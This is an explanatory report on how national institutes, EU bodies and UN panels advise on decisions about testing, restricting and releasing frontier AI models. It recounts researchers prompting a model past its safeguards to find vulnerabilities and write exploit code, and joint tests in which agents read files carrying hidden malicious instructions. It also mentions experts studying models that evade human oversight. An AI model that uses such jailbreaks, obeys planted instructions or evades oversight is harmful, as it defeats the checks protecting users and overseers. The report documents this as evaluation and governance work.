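# How international bodies advise on national decisions about frontier AI models

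## Who decides about frontier models, and where outside advice can enter

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank in Washington, writes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that three US companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have a clear lead in building such models. Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also build them.

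National governments, and the European Union for its own market, increasingly decide whether and how developers test, restrict and release frontier AI models. When the US government restricts an American model, users in other countries can lose access the same evening. Their governments have no vote in the decision, but they can supply test results, expert judgement and warnings.

Much of that information comes from national AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US institute is part of the Commerce Department and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until it was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Several institutes cooperate in an international network. An institute has a non-voting role when it tests a model that another government will decide about. A non-voting role is a recognised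 way to inform a decision without a share in making it, such as a seat, a panel, a report or a test result. Expert panels and international organisations can also hold such roles. Whether these roles gain influence over time depends first on who makes the final decision, and about what.

### Licensing, evaluation and release

Licensing decisions determine whether a developer or a model may operate. Evaluation decisions determine what testers examine, who the testers are and what threshold they apply. Release decisions determine when a model is released, to whom and with what safeguards, and include delaying, limiting access to or withdrawing a model. Different people or bodies can have the final say on each type of decision, and the usefulness of outside advice can vary too. For example, a foreign laboratory with a good test for attack code can help an evaluator, but it can offer much less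 help to a minister who is about to sign an export order.

The table shows who had the final say in autumn 2026. The last column lists the most plausible opportunity for a foreign or international adviser to give input.

| Decision | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China | Opening for an outside adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | No general licence; the Commerce Department required an export licence for two models in June 2026 | No licence before launch | No licence | The Cyberspace Administration registers public services before launch | Narrow: evidence on risk, sent to the authority or through the developer |
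| Evaluation | The National Security Agency's director applies a classified threshold; developers choose whether to take part | Developers test under binding duties; the European Commission can run its own evaluation | Developers and AISI agree on the tests | Developers test to a state standard; the regulator checks | Widest: test results, methods, appointment as an expert |
| Release | The developer, under government pressure since June 2026 | The developer; the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | The developer | The developer, after registration | Findings that reach the developer or the authority before the launch date |

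### The United States, June to October 2026

American officials tested frontier models well before they restricted any, and developers still decided whether to release them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists five developers that agreed to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In May 2026 CAISI reported a total of about 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul.

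The White House changed its approach because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Officials drafted an executive order, but President Trump pulled one version on 21 May out of concern that it would hold American companies back. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, recounts that this draft would reportedly have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June reduced that period to 30 days.

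Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, designates a model a "covered frontier model" if its capabilities exceed a threshold set in the benchmarking process. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model meets the designation, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

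The 30 days end with the release to those trusted partners. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), another law firm's summary, counts the 30 days back from public release, contrary to the order's text. The difference matters to outside testers because the partner stage can leave more time between the government's review and the public launch. The text offers foreign institutes little else. Officials are to share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". The section does not mention foreign governments or name CAISI, although the Commerce Department has a consultative role.

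Section 3(c) bars interpreting these provisions as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Crowell & Moring adds that the order gives the government no power to stop a public launch.

Ten days later the government used a different body of law, export controls, to restrict two Anthropic models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of the models to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check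 users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The cause was a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter contained no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It later tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

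The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence. In the letter granting this permission, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks", roughly the danger of the model reaching the wrong users, and that he found the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models, and access returned the next day, though Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. In return, according to the Atlantic Council's account of Lutnick's letter, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

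Before the launch, UK AISI joined the US government and private testers in attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour. The letter of 12 June came anyway. During the negotiations Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests), which by the company's figures blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The controls ended soon afterwards. Anthropic mentions no foreign institute in its history of those weeks. This is a single case, told largely by the company concerned, but it suggests that once evaluation has turned into a licensing dispute, a foreign tester may have no place in the talks, even though the deciding government's own tester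 does.

The directive's legal basis was weak, and a customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn it. Mayer Brown's lawyers say the letter was the first time the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numerical parameters it acquires in training). The department also treated remote use of the model as an export, which contradicted three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

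Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to around 20 companies, all approved by the government, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called the arrangement a "short-term step" and said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

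Clearance took less than two weeks. A source confirmed the administration's approval on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public launch followed on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the preceding weeks. He also said the company made many changes during those talks, according to the headline of Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

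The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to de facto licensing. It says the president now determines what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets early access and when it can be released to the public, without explicit authority from Congress. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to the secrecy and the absence of limits.

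Section 3(c) of the order expressly denies this, but the denial covers only what section 3 authorises. It doesn't apply to the export-control law that Lutnick invoked, or to a request that a company feels unable to refuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were subject to an actual licence requirement, though one for exports. For GPT-5.6 there was a request, and OpenAI complied two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its newest products. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the government's leverage, but it overstates how settled the system is, since the evidence is two cases within a month and nobody outside a small circle knows the criteria.

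De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, contrasts a governance process, which has published thresholds and bounded timelines, with discretion, which rests on relationships. Secret thresholds make advising harder for an institute abroad, because it cannot easily address them with evidence. The administration finalised the voluntary framework in August, but it was still unpublished in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 13 October, Conner (2026) listed among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the widest opening for outside advice in the table would be much narrower for American models.

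State laws may offer another route for outside advice. CSIS finds that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks but leave outside evaluation optional, while the recently approved Illinois S.B. 315 requires third-party evaluation. None of the three is a licensing law, but the Illinois law creates demand for independent testers, which foreign bodies might or might not be able to meet.

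### The European Union as adviser and decision-maker

For its member states, the EU is an international body that can act only where they have given it power by treaty. They have given it a great deal of power over general-purpose AI models. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission alone supervises the providers of these models, through its AI Office. It has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. National authorities can ask the Commission to act, and member states advise it through a joint board, but even a large member state has no vote in an individual case.

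The Act does not require a licence before launch, but providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and a broader set of harms than any current US state law, partly because the Commission can designate smaller models directly.

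Outside expertise has a stronger legal basis here than in Washington. The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. However, the Act does not require third-party evaluations, so the experts' role depends on the Commission choosing to appoint them. The Commission's authority is also limited to the European market. It can keep a model out of that market but cannot make a foreign government allow access to one. In June, European users of Fable 5 lost access through a decision in Washington in which the Commission had no vote.

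### Voluntary access in the UK, registration in China

No UK law obliges a developer to submit a frontier model for testing, so AISI tests models by agreement and the developer still decides whether to release them. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues nonetheless regard the government's role in evaluation as more institutionalised in the UK than under the American framework.

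China comes closest to licensing in the ordinary sense. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The procedure is formally a filing, but a provider cannot lawfully launch without it, so it works much like a permit. Developers test their own models against a national standard, with banks of test questions and minimum pass rates, and regulators run their own checks.

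The rules apply to services based on their reach among the public, and much of the testing concerns prohibited content. They do not cover a highly capable model that its developer uses only in-house. A foreign institute that wanted to raise a cyber risk, for example, would have no recognised role in the mandatory check before launch, and the test is designed largely for other questions. Outside advisers would probably do better to seek changes to the technical standard, which would apply to every later registration, but they would have to work through Chinese experts.

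## Choosing the form of the advice

An adviser without a vote can attend the meetings of an official body, send a formal warning, test models on the authority's behalf, or publish a general assessment for every government to read. The EU's AI Act provides for the first three. Member states sit on its AI Board, and a few non-voting participants also attend. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing a serious risk. The Commission can also hire or appoint outsiders to evaluate models. The *International AI Safety Report* is a general assessment, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also produces them.

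The table compares these forms by five questions.

| Form | Who appoints the adviser? | What may the adviser see? | What starts the advice? | Must anyone answer? | Is the advice public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat without a vote (EU AI Board) | The Act names two EU bodies; the Board invites others | What the Board discusses | A meeting or an invitation | No | Partly, through minutes |
| Qualified alert (EU scientific panel) | The Commission, after an open call | Public evidence, plus company documents if the AI Office agrees to request them | The panel's own suspicion, then a majority vote | Yes: the AI Office must act or close the alert within two weeks | Not necessarily |
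| Evaluation for the Commission | The Commission | The model, possibly with its source code | A decision by the Commission | No | No general rule |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Governments nominate reviewers; an independent team writes | Existing research | A new edition, so far about once a year | No | Yes |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | Existing research | An annual report, with shorter briefs as needed | No, but governments discuss the report at a yearly meeting | Yes |

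Of these forms of advice, only the alert gives the recipient a deadline. Evaluators can get the closest access to a model, but only when the Commission asks them to evaluate it.

### Seats without a vote

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board. The Board's rules of procedure (European Commission, 2024) let an alternate attend and vote on the representative's behalf.

Two EU bodies take part in the Board without voting. Under the European Commission's *Article 65* text, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, participates as an observer. The AI Office attends meetings without voting, but it also runs the secretariat, convenes the meetings at the chair's request and prepares the agenda. Because it also enforces the rules for frontier models, it hardly needs a vote to influence the Board.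 The Supervisor has none of those jobs. A foreign institute with observer status would be in the Supervisor's position and would have to rely on its knowledge to influence the Board.

Because the Board does not decide about individual models, an observer worried about one would have to persuade national representatives, who would then have to persuade the Commission. This route is most useful when the AI Office is about to act, because the Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and inform the Board before taking measures in response to an alert.

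Places on the Board are scarce even for EU bodies. When the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national data protection authorities cooperate, and the Supervisor commented jointly on changes to the Act, they asked for the EDPB to have observer status too. The amended text still names only the Supervisor. Other EU agencies have a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, a broader body for industry, civil society and academia. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* lists the Agency for Fundamental Rights and the cybersecurity agency ENISA among them. The Board may invite forum representatives to its sub-groups as observers.

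Article 65 reserves no place on the Board for international organisations. The Board can invite "other national and Union authorities, bodies or experts" case by case, but it is unclear whether that wording covers them. The closest thing to a foreign seat is in the minutes of the European Commission's *AI Board meeting* (2025), which list Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway as participants. All three belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which extends the EU's single market to them, so their presence is little guide to whether Japan's AI institute or a UN agency could get a place.

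None of the American, British or Chinese rules described above gives an international body such a seat, but an unpublished agreement between agencies could have created one. Medicines regulation has gone further by giving foreign regulators seats in some EU assessments.

### The scientific panel

The European Commission opened applications for the scientific panel in June 2025 and announced its members on 1 June 2026, two months before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). According to the call for applicants (European Commission, 2025), the panel's tasks include warning the AI Office of systemic risks, helping to develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods, and advising on which models to classify as posing systemic risk.

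The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Panel members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity and must be independent of companies that provide AI models. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU or EEA country. Each of those countries should have at least one expert on the panel if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three.

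Eleven of the 60 members on the list published by the European Commission come from outside the EU and the EEA, one fewer than the rules permit. Canada, the UK and the US have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, from Ireland. Membership gives foreign experts a real way to influence EU decisions, but members do not represent their governments or employers, so a foreign institute cannot send a delegate.

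The national quotas were controversial. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressured the Commission into including the quotas, using their power to approve the regulation. He doubted that very small countries could each supply an expert on advanced AI, and he wanted more people with direct experience of testing companies' models as outsiders. All 27 member states ended up with at least one national on the panel. Judging whether expertise suffered would require a record of the panel's work, not just its members' nationalities.

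### From suspicion to a decision

The path from a panel member's concern to a measure against a model has six steps.

1. The panel must have "reason to suspect" a problem. The European Commission's *Article 90* text gives two grounds: a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the individual calculations that computers perform. The Commission can also classify a model below that level.
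2. Members gather evidence. They can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and if three of them ask, the chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing. To see a company's unpublished documents, the member in charge of a task (the rapporteur) needs the support of a third of the panel, which means 20 people at its present size. The AI Office then decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
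3. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all members, or 31 out of 60.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface. It must give a contact at the company, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.
5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to launch measures. If it decides against them, it closes the alert. It can also ask for more information, and the two weeks do not start until that arrives.
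6. If the AI Office wants to act, it first informs the Board. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise the Commission on the measures.

The Commission has to process an alert, but it doesn't have to investigate, because Article 90 provides only that it "may" use its powers. The Act's preamble is more forceful, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* reproduces its passage about alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". A recital helps lawyers interpret a law but does not normally create a duty of its own, so the Commission can still decide whether to investigate.

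The AI Office must give reasons when it refuses to request company documents for the panel, but the implementing regulation does not require reasons for closing an alert. An alert therefore does not create a full duty to respond, which would require the decision-maker to answer in writing and explain any departure from the advice.

If the Commission acts, it can use all its powers over providers. The European Commission's *Article 92* text specifically mentions an alert about a concrete risk as a reason for an evaluation. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission may then request mitigation measures under *Article 93*. That test does not apply to requests for a restriction, withdrawal or recall, but any request must be "necessary and appropriate".

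After an alert, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Anthropic's talks with the US government in June 2026 likewise ended in promises from the company, but in the EU a formal decision would turn such promises into obligations.

The panel has two practical weaknesses. First, it can start work on an alert without permission, but only a rapporteur can ask for company documents, and the Commission or the secretariat, which the AI Office helps run, appoints rapporteurs. Second, the regulation provides pay for rapporteurs and contributors on tasks that the AI Office has requested, but it gives members no clear right to payment for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. An expert with a full-time job might reasonably hesitate to work on one.

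No qualified alert is publicly known so far. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, mentions none, but an alert could exist without being published because the transparency rules exempt confidential business information and the EU's strategic interests. The panel was then only five months old, so the absence of an alert is weak evidence about whether the procedure works. On 9 October, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, whether people can still monitor models, and what happens when AI systems help to improve themselves. Such a meeting lets experts raise a concern with officials before 31 of them are ready to sign a warning about a named product.

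### Evaluators working for the Commission

An adviser can also work directly for the decision-maker. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel among the experts who evaluate a model. These experts may get access to the model through an API (an interface that lets other software use the model) or further technical means, including the source code. A panel member who takes on an evaluation may have to give up a panel task if the two conflict.

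The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had already hired several outside specialists to help its regulators notice signs that models might evade human oversight. One is METR, an American research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own. This is one of the clearest cases of a foreign organisation with a paid role in supervising frontier models. Because the panel's nationality quotas apply to individual experts, they do not cover this contract.

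When METR works for the Commission under contract, the Commission sets the questions. METR therefore can't use the contract to investigate a model that the Commission would rather leave alone, whereas the scientific panel can vote for an alert. An independent institute is freer to choose its questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, the UK's AISI responded to Anthropic's Mythos within six days by publishing extensive tests of cyber capabilities, but its work depends on the goodwill of developers. The newsletter summarises an analysis by a commentator named Farrell, who recommends combining British technical skill with the EU's legal powers and strengthening the scientific panel.

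### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, and the second (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the second report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Staff from the UK's AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

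More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an expert advisory panel, which gives "technical feedback only" on the draft and endorses no policy. Companies and civil society groups also review the draft. The writers consider all reviewers' comments but keep full discretion over the text. The Report contains no specific policy recommendations and does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

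The nominees can't decide what the Report concludes, but some of them work close to people who make decisions about models. The UK government's list of advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, names an adviser from the European AI Office as the EU's nominee and a deputy general counsel from the Commerce Department as the US nominee. According to the list, nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. The 2026 edition names every country and organisation on the earlier list except the United States, but it introduces the names with the word "including", so the omission does not prove that the US left. If it did leave, the Report lost a direct link to the department that imposed export controls on Anthropic's models four months later.

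### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN panel has a broader membership and a different line of authority. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by adopting *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

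The panel's main task is an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It can also write thematic briefs and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The mandate excludes military uses of AI. This could keep the panel from addressing some of the most sensitive security questions, including those behind the classified cyber threshold that the NSA applies in the United States.

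Governments discuss the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. The Dialogue has no power over any model. Its co-chairs write a summary, and after the second meeting in 2027 they are to seek common understandings among governments on priorities for AI governance. These understandings will contribute to a review of the UN's Global Digital Compact, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

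The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, appeared on 1 July, five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva. The report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to human rights, and warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. A free scientific assessment may be more useful to those countries than to the United States or the United Kingdom, which have their own institutes.

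Before the resolution, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), researchers at Oxford, proposed giving governments more control. Their *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a council of 40 member states that would approve the annual report and could change its wording by a two-thirds majority. Individual states could add dissenting footnotes. They reasoned that governments are more likely to publicise and use a report they have approved. However, two-thirds of a political council could also vote to remove a scientific finding. The General Assembly chose to appoint experts and gave no council of states power over their report. That protects the findings but makes it easier for governments to ignore a report they never approved.

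### What a general assessment can influence

Reports of this kind are badly suited to decisions about a single model. Both bodies mainly synthesise existing research, and neither has the power to demand access to an unreleased model. They also work to an annual schedule. The second *International AI Safety Report* came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the UN panel published its first report on the day access to Fable 5 returned.

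The UN panel's caution adds to the delay. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, as saying that it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That makes the report more reliable, but in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, the important evidence is new and experts disagree about it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives an example of how the two kinds of work relate. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The tests came before the release decisions, and the Report described them afterwards.

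Advice on thresholds and vocabulary is more promising, because officials choose these months or years ahead and need definitions that experts in many countries accept. Morse and colleagues wanted one of the UN panel's working groups to agree on a definition of risk and suggest thresholds for evaluating capabilities. Some officials already use this language. In a foreword to the 2026 Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw highlights "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments, which are promises to take set precautions if a model reaches a given capability. However, a foreword is likely to favour the report it introduces, and highlighting these ideas does not make them rules.

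The UN panel's report also warns that by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. This is very close to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, so the similarity may reflect his thinking more than the spread of an idea among governments.

Official texts so far give little support to the claim that these reports have influenced thresholds. The EU's best-known threshold, 10^25 operations, can't have come from the Report, because the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 and the first edition appeared ten months later. The Commission's March 2025 regulation on its scientific panel could have cited that edition but did not. Nor did the UN resolution of August 2025, which set up a body with a very similar task. The influence is plausible but unproven. Two texts are a small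 sample, and a proper search of national laws and regulators' decisions might still find citations.

Influence through shared experts is easier to document, although it would not show up in citations. Bengio also sits on the EU's scientific panel, as do Maksym Andriushchenko, Charlotte Stix and Fredrik Heintz, who contributed to the 2026 Report. The panel's chair reviewed the Report informally. These experts can bring the Report's concepts to the panel, which advises on classifying models and can issue alerts.

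### Which form suits which decision

For evaluation decisions, the best form of advice is testing done under an appointment or contract, because the evaluator may get access to the model and the decision-maker has asked for the result. An institute that cannot get either can still influence testing methods, for example through joint exercises in which several institutes run agreed tests on the same model. The EU panel's work on benchmarks is another way to influence methods. A non-voting seat on a body that adopts tests is also useful if the body discusses them first.

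Advice on a release decision needs to give a specific finding about the model in question. In the EU, the qualified alert suits these decisions because the AI Office has to act on it or close it, and the Commission can go as far as requesting a recall. But the panel first has to assemble a majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to respond. That may be too slow for some decisions, since the American controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. Where no alert procedure exists, an outside institute would do better to send a short technical finding to both the developer and the authority than to wait for the next annual report.

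Licensing is the hardest decision for an international body to influence. General assessments can help officials define what a licence should require, especially while a government is still writing its rules. Once an authority is considering an individual licence, the discussion may be confidential and mostly between the authority and the company, as it was in Washington in June 2026. A standing non-voting seat would be most useful at that stage, provided its holder could see the evidence and speak before the authority decided.

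## Working through the network of national AI institutes

National AI institutes compare their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network cannot license a model, demand access to one or delay a launch, and its guidance does not bind its members. Any influence it has is indirect. If the institutes agree on how to test a model, a government that relies on one of them will be using methods the others helped develop.

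### Origin and membership

According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Network builds on a statement of intent on AI safety science that governments released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. It started in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. These members differ slightly from the governments behind the Seoul Declaration, to which the statement was an annex. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) lists Germany and Italy among the original signatories, but neither has its own seat in the Network. Kenya is a member but was not on that list, and China is in neither group.

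In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and changed the network's name from International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK became its coordinator. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's press release about the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to the group's "evolving priorities". The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year.

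The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice document. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the next guidance will focus particularly on AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out several steps on their own.

### How a joint testing exercise works

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines all three joint testing exercises that the Network had published by October 2026. The third, from July 2025, shows the procedure best. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) explains that the main purpose of this exercise was to find problems in the methods, and that the models' scores were secondary.

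The members first chose what to test. Singapore's institute led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK's AISI led one on cybersecurity. In Singapore's strand, the institutes tested two models as agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one. Two other models served as automated judges, and the report doesn't name any of the four.

The institutes then adapted most of the tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including phishing and impersonation. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group consisted of innocent but vague or risky requests, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. All the tools were simulations, so no agent could send real money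 or real data.

The members then translated the tasks from English into eight languages, and native speakers checked the results. Code was harder to translate than ordinary text. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent's score might reflect the translation error.

Before human scoring began, Singapore wrote guides so that annotators in every country would use the same categories. An agent passed a harmful task only by refusing it outright, but refusing a harmless request counted as a failure.

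Singapore ran the main tests for every language on its own platform, Moonshot, and sent the results to the other institutes for scoring. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. Much of the joint work in Singapore's strand was therefore translation and scoring. In the cybersecurity strand, three members ran tests, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

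Finally, the institutes reconciled the results. Singapore kept the automated judges' verdicts off the main scoring sheets because participants in the previous exercise had worried that the verdicts would sway people. The annotators discussed borderline cases, such as whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Where a human and an automated judge disagreed, the published pass rate used the human's verdict.

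### Results of the three exercises

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Multilingual exercise, February 2025 | Agent exercise, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models as agents |
| Languages | 14 in the language test | 10 | 9 |
| Tests | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language |
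| Main result | Much better scores in English than in Yoruba and Swahili | On average, 85.1% and 73.7% of answers acceptable | On average, 46% and 23% of tasks passed |

For the last two exercises, the rows on languages, tests and results cover the strands led by Singapore.

The pilot was small. The three lead institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and the US institute ran the comparison across languages. Other members contributed "input", but the report does not name them.

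For the multilingual exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards in other languages were generally slightly weaker than in English, and that protection against jailbreaking was weakest. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8% for one and 14% for the other. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories.

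The agents did much worse than the chat models in the earlier exercise. Across the nine languages, the larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Seah and colleagues warn against comparing the two exercises directly because the models, tasks and risks differed, but they think the drop may point to a real difficulty in making agents safe.

### How far the method changed the scores

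The choice of who did the scoring had the biggest measured effect. In the multilingual exercise, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often the model gave a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning. One prompt asked whether the user could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model listed the practical requirements and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge rated this acceptable, but the human annotator thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

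Disagreement was higher still for agents, ranging from 15% to 36% across languages for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which the humans counted as partial compliance and some judges as a pass. In one case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans, although both were stricter in Mandarin.

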